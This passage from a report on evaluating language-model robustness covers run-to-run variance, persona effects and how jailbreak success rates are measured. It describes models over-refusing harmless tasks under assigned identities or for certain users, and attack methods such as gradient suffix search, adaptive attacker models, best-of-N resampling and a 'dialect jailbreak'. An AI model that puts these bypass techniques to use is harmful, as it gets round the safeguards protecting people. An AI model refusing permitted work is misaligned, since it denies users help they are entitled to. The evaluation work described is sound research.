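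A single run of a few hundred items can be enough to estimate how often a model complies on average, but it is unreliable for identifying which prompts the model handles safely or counting the flips that a perturbation causes.

Xie and colleagues also reran six models with greedy decoding and concluded that it made no significant difference. The changes in fulfilment rate ranged from a 3-point fall to a 5-point rise. The 5-point rise, for Vicuna-7B, is more than twice the largest standard deviation that random sampling could produce at that fulfilment rate (2.2 points), so temperature may have had some effect on that model. The direction of the effect isn't predictable. In Larsen's data, compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because some of the responses were too incoherent to be useful.

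### Two results at temperature 0

Larsen found flips on 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0. Zhou and colleagues ran 370 harmful requests five times each at temperature 0 on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and no request that got a safe response on the canonical run got an unsafe one on a repeat. With 370 requests, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 1.0%, well below Larsen's figures. DeepSeek-V3 had no such flips even though 98% of its repeats differed in wording.

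One difference is the number of labels. Zhou and colleagues recorded only whether a response gave usable harmful content, while Larsen also had a middle category for partial compliance. When Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, the average flip rate over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the flipping prompts had only moved between refusal and partial compliance. If the flips at temperature 0 shrank in the same proportion, they would still affect about 2% to 5.5% of prompts. The labels therefore probably explain a large part of the gap, but not all of it.

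Judge noise explains some of the rest. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, whereas Zhou and colleagues set theirs to 0. To measure the noise, Larsen looked at prompts for which all five responses at temperature 0 were identical, character for character, so that any flip had to come from the judge. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of 154 such prompts, or 5.8%. At the same rate across all 876 prompts, the judge would account for about 51 of the 81 flips Larsen observed. The sample is small, and the 95% interval around 5.8% would allow anything from 27 flips to all 81.

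For Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the judge gave mixed labels on only 1 of 643 prompts with identical responses, so nearly all of the model's 45 or so flips occurred where the wording of the response had changed. Some of these flips could still be judge noise, because the identical responses may well be mostly short, plain refusals, which are easy to label. A judge is more likely to be inconsistent on a long response full of caveats.

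The choice of requests probably matters too. Much of the instability Larsen found came from copyright requests, whereas Zhou and colleagues used only requests involving physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing. They also used different models and cut responses off at 256 tokens, half of Larsen's limit, which leaves less room for a response to reach harmful detail.

Larsen's data are public, so someone could settle much of this without rerunning the models. They would relabel the temperature-0 responses using the yes-or-no question and a judge at temperature 0, then leave out the copyright requests. Until then, neither 0% nor 12% is a safe default for another test. The baseline depends on the labels, the judge, the requests and the model, so each tester has to measure it.

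### Variation in reasoning tasks

*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured variation between repeat runs on harder tasks. It tested 12 models, and separately tested 10 reasoning strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The strategies included step-by-step reasoning and searching through several partial solutions. The study ran each model and each strategy 30 times on six tasks, including maths puzzles, programming and sonnet writing. On HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts, the leading strategy outscored the runner-up in only 77% of paired runs.

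Lowering the temperature didn't reduce the spread of scores, which was about as wide at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes wider. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest batching and other server effects as possible causes, along with randomness in the strategies themselves. A strategy that picks partial solutions at random stays random whatever the model's temperature. A strategy with many steps also feeds each response into the next, so a one-token difference can grow. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a single multiple-choice answer varies at temperature 0.

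Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised the average score but did not change the spread across runs. On a number puzzle where a program can compute exact ratings of partial solutions, using those ratings instead of the model's own narrowed the spread. Most providers offer no dependable way to fix a seed, so repeated runs are often the only way to see the spread. Thirty runs brought the median width of the 95% interval below two points.

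In ReasonBENCH, repeat effects account for only 1.2% of the variance in item scores across strategies and 0.6% across models, but this term only captures whole runs that come out better or worse than others. About a quarter of the variance (24.8% and 26.7%, respectively) remains after the analysis accounts for the task, the item, the system, how each system does on each item, the run and the number of tokens used. With 30 runs of every item, most of this remainder should be the same system getting the same item right on one run and wrong on the next. Individual results vary a lot while the averages barely move, as in the refusal example.

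### Wording against sampling in creative tasks

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) directly compared the effects of prompts and sampling in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 samples per prompt, at the providers' default settings. They measured the originality of the ideas with a scoring program, and fluency as the number of ideas in a response. The table shows the share of variance from each source.

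| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Resampling the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The rest comes from particular models responding differently to particular prompts. The prompt affects originality more than three times as much as resampling does, but resampling affects fluency eight times as much as the prompt does. A tester who compared two prompts on fluency with one sample each would therefore mostly be measuring chance.

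The 36.4% doesn't measure how sensitive models are to harmless rewording, because five of the ten prompts were deliberate attempts to change the response. One told the model it was the most creative person on the planet and another told it to avoid generic ideas, which makes them different requests rather than perturbations. The four minor variants (a rewording, a formatting rule, a new order and random typos) scored about the same as the baseline prompt on originality, but the formatting rule, which banned titles and colons, reduced the number of ideas.

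The 10.6% for resampling also depends on what counts as one result. Each response contained about 48 ideas on average, and its originality score is the mean across them, which smooths out much of the randomness. A user who reads only the first idea would see more variation between runs. The data include 100 samples per model for the baseline prompt and each minor variant, so repeating the analysis on those five prompts would show how the effect of minor rewording compares with that of resampling the same prompt.

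## Personas and added context

In the plastic-bottle study, one prompt told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. Researchers call a line like this a persona, but they also use the word for a description of the user or a prompt rewritten in a particular person's voice. Emotional or urgent framing is closely related, since it also adds context without changing what the person wants to know.

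| Perturbation | Example | What it tells the model |
|---|---|---|
| Role for the model | "You are a lawyer. Which planet is closest to the Sun?" | How to behave |
| Description of the user | "I am a lawyer. Which planet is closest to the Sun?" | Who is asking |
| Rewritten voice | "Quick one mate, which planet's nearest the Sun?" | Who might be asking |
| Emotional or urgent framing | "Please hurry, my exam starts soon! Which planet is closest to the Sun?" | How much the answer matters, and how soon |

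There is much less evidence about the last row than about the others. Romanou and colleagues group emotional phrases with personas, so their main results can't isolate the effect of urgency.

### When the answer should stay the same

A typing error that doesn't obscure the meaning leaves the correct answer unchanged, but adding a persona may change it. This is also why added context gets low same-meaning rates. To decide what to expect, a tester can ask whether the added fact would give a competent and fair person a good reason to change the part of the answer being scored. If not, the answer should stay the same, and a change is a failure. If so, the tester should write down the expected change in advance and check for that instead. Items on which reasonable people disagree don't belong in either test.

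If a primary school teacher asks which planet is closest to the Sun, mentioning the teacher's job in the prompt should not change which planet the model names. It could change the reading level of the answer, because a teacher may want simpler wording, so a test should not count that change as an inconsistency.

If someone asks whether to skip breakfast to lose weight, a model has a very good reason to change its advice when they add "I am recovering from an eating disorder", but not when they add "My favourite colour is green". *Safer for Whom?* (2026) uses both kinds of detail. It takes real questions from an eating disorder support forum and adds user descriptions that vary in vulnerability, body mass index, gender and race. It then scores every response for the same seven kinds of safety risk, allowing the advice to differ between users.

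The effects of giving the model a role are harder to judge because a role is partly an instruction. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) proposes three requirements: an expert role in the right field should not lower performance, irrelevant details such as a name should have no effect, and relevant details such as education should move performance in the expected direction. A model that does worse at maths when playing an uneducated person meets the third requirement. A robustness test that treats any drop in performance as a failure would penalise the same behaviour, so the tester has to decide whether the model is supposed to act out the role.

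### Role prompts and factual accuracy

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested nine open models on 2,410 MMLU questions, using prompts with 162 roles. No role significantly improved accuracy over using no role, most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Describing the listener ("You are talking to a fireman") worked slightly better than assigning the role to the model.

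Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy considerably, but automatic methods of choosing a role often did no better than picking one at random. With 162 attempts per question, a model whose answers change haphazardly will often be right at least once, so the gain in accuracy is weak evidence that roles help.

Some of a persona's effect might come from the change in wording. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) tested this in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* by comparing 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases in all seven models and on all five datasets.

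Longer role descriptions seem to reduce accuracy more. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. They also found that giving models the role of a "Safety Monitor" raised refusals on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. Because that role calls for caution, the increase shows a model following an instruction rather than failing a robustness test.

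Irrelevant details can also affect performance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave nine open models a name or a favourite colour on 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the detail, this changed performance significantly on 14% to 59% of tasks, with drops of almost 30 points. These figures use the worst result among twelve names or six colours, and the worst of twelve results will tend to fall below the baseline even if names have no effect. However, a separate analysis of all the personas also found a significant average drop for names and colours, so the choice of the worst result can't explain the whole effect. A program extracted the answers by matching patterns, so some of the lost points may reflect a changed answer format.

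Personas seem to affect the factual accuracy of newer models less. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), ten personas changed the average accuracy of frontier models by at most 0.8 points, but Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 points and another model lost five or six points under every persona. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports that effects on reasoning tasks were close to noise in a 14-billion-parameter model, while effects on instruction following stayed large at every model size.

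In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of instruction following in frontier models. They took requests from real chat logs in which users had given the model a role, and made a second version of each without the role. Both versions contained the same checkable rules, such as using exactly eight sentences or no commas. When the role was added, the share of responses that followed the rules fell by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 30 for Llama 3.3 70B. Longer responses didn't explain the loss.

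A model should follow a rule about commas whatever role it is given, so those losses are failures. Ji and colleagues separately scored qualities that a role may rightly change, such as the depth of expert content, which rose by 8 points for GPT-5.4 and hardly changed for Claude. A score that measured only whether the response changed would have counted the broken rules and the improvements together.

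### Reasoning under an assigned identity

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, told models to answer as one of 19 kinds of people, such as "a physically-disabled person" or "a lifelong Republican". They used 24 datasets covering subjects from maths and programming to law. For each identity and dataset, they averaged nine runs, three with each of three wordings of the instruction.

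GPT-3.5's accuracy was on average 33% lower, in relative terms, when it answered as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one, even though a physical disability has no bearing on knowledge of chemistry or history. In 58% of its errors as a disabled person, the model declined to answer, for example by saying that the disability prevented it from doing the calculation. In the rest, it answered incorrectly without any such warning. Telling the model to answer as "a human" made no significant difference, so the instruction to adopt a persona doesn't alone explain the loss.

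Gupta and colleagues counted an identity as showing bias if accuracy fell significantly on at least one dataset. By that standard, 80% of identities showed bias in the main GPT-3.5 version and 42% in GPT-4-Turbo. But an identity with no effect has 24 chances to fail. If each test has a 2.5% chance of a false drop and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.975²⁴ ≈ 0.46

GPT-4-Turbo's 42% could therefore be mostly chance, unless the rule for significance was stricter than this. Chance can't explain the result for physical disability in GPT-3.5, which covered 23 of the 24 datasets.

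In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether assigned identities make models refuse harmless tasks, using 15 identities, 16 open models and nine wordings. On average, the models refused 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence follows from another and 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of requests, while the newer and smaller Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated persona effects, and that the model and task matter more.

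That conclusion fits some models better than others. Llama 2 13B refused about 75% of the offensiveness requests without a persona, and adding one raised the rate by only 12 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B refused almost none without a persona and 13% with one, so the persona accounted for nearly all its refusals. The offensiveness ratings are not a good test of invariance, because different people may reasonably find different things offensive.

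This evidence does not settle whether current frontier models still reason worse when assigned an identity. The small shifts on Igbo culture are reassuring, but cultural questions are a poor substitute for the maths and science problems on which GPT-3.5 did badly. Repeating the 2023 experiment on current models, with a correction for the number of tests, would give a much better answer.

### Who the user seems to be

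Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, opened each conversation with a short biography of the user and then made a sensitive request. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 refused to write political arguments or proposals.

| Request | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 refused requests for prohibited information more often when the user was a woman, Asian-American or young. It also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers more often across all types of request. These gaps are hard to justify because the request is the same whoever makes it. Extra caution may be right with a 13-year-old, but not with a woman.

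The study used only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for only some users, so the gaps would probably be smaller on ordinary requests. A language model wrote five biographies for each identity. As a check, Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group. Refusals of prohibited information differed significantly between the sets, but refusals of political requests did not. The political result is therefore fairly reliable, while the gender gap for prohibited information may partly come from the particular biographies.

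Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stating an identity with writing in a dialect. They asked two open models to complete 2,219 text fragments about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this", or with "White" or "Singaporean" in place of "Black". Others had no biography and gave the instruction in standard English, African American Vernacular English or Singlish (Singaporean English). One model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. In the other, Gemma-3-12B, stating a Black identity raised the estimated probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a white one. Writing in dialect brought Gemma's refusals close to zero, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak" because it gets past the model's safeguards.

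Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures to complete a fragment were outright refusals on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is an understandable response to half a sentence. The Black biography produced 630 evasions and the white and Singaporean biographies together produced 848, while plain standard English produced only 95. Adding a biography therefore seems to cause much of the trouble, whatever identity it states. African American Vernacular English did no better than plain standard English, with 116 evasions, but Singlish did, with 16. The comparison between biographies is cleaner because they differ by one word, and in that comparison the Black user did get worse service.

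For this reason, a neutral description is a useful baseline. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) tested six models on 654 posts about suicidal thoughts. With no special instructions, describing the writer as a student or a teacher changed a model's refusal rate by at most 1.8 percentage points compared with giving no identity. The models' refusal rates with no identity ranged from 0.2% to 15.9%, so the choice of model mattered far more than either description. When the prompt included guidelines for clinicians, the largest change was 3.4 points, as one model's refusal rate fell from 7.8% with no identity to 4.4% for a student.

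Refusal rates can also miss worse answers. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) collected 450 responses to mental health questions in which the user identified as straight or LGBTQIA+, or gave no identity. None of the responses were refusals, but when a gay man asked about depression caused by chronic pain, the response assumed experiences related to his identity that he had never mentioned.

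Persona results may not carry over to another model or wording. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how 57 attributes, such as tolerance of risk, shifted small open models between two answers. They then learned how training had changed these effects in one model and used that pattern to predict the changes in another. The pattern added almost nothing to a simple adjustment for overall strength. In all six model pairs tested, reusing a pattern after rewording the prompt also gave worse predictions than learning a new one. A persona test therefore needs several wordings of each description and needs to be repeated for each new model.

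### Why personas need a separate score

Combining personas and typing errors in one robustness score can hide unfair treatment. The table shows an invented example of how many accuracy points two models lose. The pooled score is the average of the typing loss and the mean loss across four user descriptions.

| | Typing errors | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
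| Model A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 3 |

Models A and B have the same pooled loss, but A handles misspellings badly for everyone, while B gives one group much worse answers. If misspellings get 90% of the weight, the pooled losses become 5.4 for A and 2.2 for B, and B looks much more robust. Gains for one group can also cancel losses for another.

Tests with typing errors measure how much accuracy drops when people make ordinary mistakes, so an average over errors at a natural rate is a reasonable result to report. Adding user descriptions instead tests fairness, or whether people who ask for the same thing get equally good answers. That requires a result for each group and the gap between the best and worst, compared with the gap that reruns or different biographies of the same group would produce.

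Published scores often combine changes that may rightly affect the answer with changes that should not. The overall average in Brittlebench includes personas along with typing errors, padding and paraphrases. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a small version of its test that gives each question one change, drawn at random from a list. The list includes the user's first language, education and insurance status, and misleading remarks such as a suggested wrong answer. Insurance status may rightly change advice about where to get treatment, but a wrong suggestion should never change the answer to a maths problem.

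In the full version, Kondrup and colleagues simulated conversations with users who had these traits before asking the test question. In some conditions, more than 17% of good answers to a set of health questions became bad ones. They say the traits, the longer conversation or both could be responsible. An equally long conversation with a user who reveals nothing would help separate these causes.

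Prompts rewritten in another voice are the hardest to separate from noise, because a dialect spelling can look like a typing error. The African American Vernacular English prompt in the dialect study has "wif" for "with", which a program that generates typing errors might also produce. As published, the prompt also contains the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick", which is not a feature of the dialect. To isolate the effect of dialect, a tester could have native speakers write the prompts, then compare the results with those from standard English prompts that contain a similar number of misspellings.

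## Adversarial text and attack success rates

An adversarial tester keeps whatever text makes the model fail, so the result depends on how hard the tester searched as well as on the model. The text may be a prefix or suffix added to a harmful request, or a new version of the request. Testers often tune it to one model.

### Average and worst case

For a harmful goal g, let f(g, v) be the probability that the model gives harmful help when the request has the wording v. If ordinary users choose wording v with frequency w(v), then

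average risk = Σ w(v) f(g, v)

An attacker who can search a whole set of wordings V can instead reach

worst case = max f(g, v), over all v in V

Suppose a model refuses 9,999 of 10,000 equally common wordings of a harmful request and always complies with the last one. The average risk is 0.01%, and a tester who tries 100 of the wordings at random will report no failures 99% of the time. An attacker who finds the last wording succeeds every time and can share it. The average is the right figure for a claim about accidents, though a service that receives a million such requests a day would still have about 100 of them. The worst case matters more for a security claim, because the attacker chooses the wording.

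There are too many possible wordings to compute the worst case, so a search gives only a lower bound on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, regularly misses failures before deployment.

A defence can also look better than it is when the attacker has a small search budget. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared a document-retrieval model before and after adversarial training. The training seemed to reduce attack success much more when the attacker's budget was small than when it was large.

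The kind of search also affects the attack success rate. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-4B and a version with extra safety training on 200 harmful requests, allowing ten tries per request. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Search that uses the model's internal gradients | 0.36 | 0.67 |
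| Rewriting by another model, guided by the responses | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Fixed templates | 0.86 | 0.83 |

A tester would conclude that the safety training did harm, helped, or made little difference, depending on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training covered only attacks in natural language. That would explain why it didn't help against the gradient search, but not why the search succeeded more often after the training.

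They also borrow from computer security the idea of a work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break a system. The gradient search needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half the requests against a model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. But the larger model takes roughly 15 times as much computation to run, so most of the increase comes from its size rather than from extra resistance. This distinction matters to a tester who wants to know whether larger models are harder to fool, though it may not matter to an attacker who pays for the computation.

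### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They draw an analogy with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. The trial is useful because those figures estimate survival among future patients. An attack success rate likewise estimates a quantity beyond the test, and this report calls that quantity the target quantity.

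A company might want to know how often someone with public access to its chatbot could get usable help with fraud in 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues divide such a question into three components, and the test uses an imperfect substitute for each.

| Component | In the fraud example | Substitute in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The response gives usable help with fraud | A judge's label |
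| Distribution of goals | The kinds of fraud that concern the company, and how common each is | A fixed list of requests |
| Conditions | Public access, 50 tries, no view of the model's internals | The attack as the tester ran it |

The tester also needs a rule for combining the tries. If one success in 50 tries is enough to count a goal as achieved, the test estimates the probability that a goal drawn from the distribution is achieved at least once under those conditions. The name "attack success rate" is then misleading, because the rate is the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeed.

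Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the target quantities be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another fails this requirement, however many patients take part. Measurement validity requires that each rate be a good estimate of its target quantity. A tester who only wants an example of a harmful response doesn't have to meet either requirement, because one real example is enough.

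Counting empty responses as failed attacks can change how two models compare. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. An adaptive search, in which an attacker model revises its text after seeing the responses, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5. Fable 5 often returned no text. Among attempts that got a response, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%. The first pair of figures suits the company in the fraud example, since an empty response stops the attacker as well as a refusal does, while the second suits a researcher who wants to know how safely each model behaves when it responds.

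The requests used in a test can also poorly represent the harmful goals they stand for. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests from a large evaluation by Chu and colleagues. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can safely give. Ten others were meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, but they found that complying would clearly violate it in only one case. Two requests were clearly allowed, and seven were borderline. A model that answers such requests may get a high attack success rate without doing anything harmful.

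### One try against hundreds

If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the chance that every try fails is 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.02, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.98.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
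|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat for their own method, which varies the sampling settings, and 0.31 for an established method that searches for a suffix. Their method drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. For the suffix method, they ran 500 search steps and then drew a single response.

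The 0.89 therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single response is. The 0.31 can't be converted into a rate for 392 tries, because it is an average over requests. If 31% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, more tries would leave the rate at 0.31, but if every request succeeded 31% of the time, 392 tries would raise it to almost 1. Huang's method may be better, but these two numbers aren't enough to show that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives the suffix method 392 tries, using suffixes from different steps of its search.

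They also repeated part of the experiment with 49 responses per setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, success became less likely for many requests, but more requests moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. That small chance hardly affects the average, but it makes at least one success in 49 responses much more likely.

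Resampling alone can therefore seem as effective as a strong attack. Chu and colleagues reported a 31% success rate for 160 unmodified requests with one response each, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, drew 50 responses to each at temperature 2.0, and found at least one success on 83% of them.

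The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Both figures include requests that a model can safely answer, so neither is a good estimate of how often the model does harm. But the result shows that an attack with 50 tries needs to beat 50 plain resamples before its success can be credited to its adversarial text.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model how p varies between requests, using a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). For a large number of tries N, their formula is approximately

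success rate ≈ 1 − c / Nᵃ

where c and a depend on the attack, the model, the judge and the requests. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the simpler formula gave an average error of 12 points. One weakness of the simpler method is that a request with no successes in 100 tries gets p = 0, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed.

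Which attack works better can also depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitals did worse than a trained attack model on the first try but better by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had a success rate of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the attack model.

Franco's results need a similar check because the two success rates against Opus 4.8 have different denominators. Fixed text transformations succeeded on 0.17% of attempts, with six attempts per request. The adaptive search succeeded on 8.5% of requests, with several rounds of search allowed for each. If the 80 successes with fixed transformations all came from different requests, they would cover 1.0% of requests. The adaptive search still succeeded on more requests, but the difference could be as small as eightfold, rather than the fiftyfold difference between 0.17% and 8.5%.

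### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can miss harmful responses and flag harmless ones. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless responses that it flags. With one response per goal, the expected rate is

reported rate = tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right on 80% of responses from each system, but it makes different kinds of errors. For system A, t = 0.76 and f = 0.16, and for system B, t = 0.90 and f = 0.30.

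A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

B looks 14 points less safe than A, although the two are equally safe. Using the same judge for both systems, even one with the same overall accuracy on both, doesn't prevent this. If the tester knows t and f for each system, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

α = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

This gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for both systems. To estimate t and f, people have to label samples of both the responses the judge flagged and those it didn't, separately for each model and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance with the same breakdown.

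False alarms matter more when an attack gets many tries. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If the errors are independent, the earlier formula gives a 98% chance of at least one flag in 392 tries, so the tester would report that attacks almost always succeed. Real errors are probably not independent, since a judge may misread the same kind of response repeatedly, but the reported success rate would still rise with the number of tries.

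*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found evidence of this problem in 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. That attack samples many randomly perturbed copies of a request, much like the random letter changes that reached a 92.6% success rate in the tests by Feng and colleagues. Some of the successes counted in that 92.6% may therefore be judge errors, although the rate was still 88.6% with a second judge.

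The four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, including the HarmBench classifier that gave the 92.6%, did little better than guessing on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The result doesn't mean that judges are this bad in general, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. For the same reason, the correction removes false alarms but can't add harmful responses the other judge missed.

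A panel of judges might solve the problem. Franco used five models from different companies and counted an attempt as a success only if at least four agreed. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded under different voting rules, for both the adaptive search and a one-shot persuasion attack. It also adds a third model, Fable 5.1.

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
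|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39 | 4.45 | 9.91 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| All 5 | 1.37 | 0.82 | 4.11 |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on the rule. Franco argues that the panel's errors leave the gaps between models intact because the same panel judged all three. That doesn't follow, because the panel may make different errors on different models, as in the example of systems A and B. The panel also saw only responses that a first scorer had flagged, and Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. A human check of flagged and unflagged responses from each model would help identify judging errors, and rerunning the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would remove the difference in attackers between it and Fable 5.1.

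### What ordinary perturbations and attacks reveal about each other

If a misspelled request gets harmful help, an attacker can send the same misspelling, so failures under ordinary perturbations are also evidence about attacks. The any-failure rate under ordinary rewording is the share of requests for which at least one variant gets harmful help. If the judge labels responses correctly, an attacker with the same variants and number of tries could succeed at least that often.

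Finding no failures is much less informative than finding some. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, replaced tokens at the same positions in ordinary text with either random tokens or tokens that a search had picked to make the text harder for the model to predict. They measured how much the model's continuation changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the change averaged 0.24 to 0.26 for searched tokens across six small models, and 0.18 for random ones. With up to 30% replaced, searched tokens still changed the continuation more in every model, but the gap was smaller.

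These replacements don't preserve meaning, and the test doesn't involve harmful requests. But it shows that the number and position of changes don't determine their effect, so random noise is a poor substitute for a search. Franco's results suggest the same for safety, since the fixed transformations were far less effective than the adaptive search, even after allowing for the different ways of counting.

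Attack results are also a poor guide to ordinary use, since a high success rate may come from strings that no customer would type. A low rate is evidence of robustness to ordinary variants only if the search covered them, and a gradient search for odd suffixes may never include a polite rewording. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, results didn't even carry over from one kind of attack to another.

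Models that handle ordinary perturbations well might still tend to resist attacks better. A researcher could test this by measuring how often each of 20 or more models gives harmful help under ordinary variants and under an attack search with a fixed budget. Both tests would use the same requests and human-checked labels. If the two rankings agreed closely, testers could use the ordinary variants, which are easier to run, to decide which models to attack first. They would still need the attacks, because even if the rankings matched perfectly, they wouldn't know how often a determined attacker succeeds against the safest model.

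## Summary numbers and shares of variance

A perturbation test produces a table of scores, with a row for each item and a column for each variant. The tester has to summarize this table in a few numbers, and different summaries can support opposite conclusions. In this invented example, a model answers four questions in three wordings, and 1 means a correct answer.

| | Variant 1 (canonical) | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Item average |
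|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Variant average | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

### Eight summaries of one table

| Summary | How to calculate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical accuracy | Share of items right on the canonical prompt | 50% |
| Mean over variants, or expected accuracy | Average of all the marks | 50% |
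| Worst variant | Lowest variant average | 25% |
| Range | Highest variant average minus the lowest | 50 points |
| Relative drop to the worst variant | 1 − 0.25/0.50 | 50% |
| Consistency | Share of variants with the item's most common mark, averaged over items | 83% |
| Strict accuracy | Share of items right on every variant | 25% |
| Any-variant accuracy | Share of items right on at least one variant | 75% |

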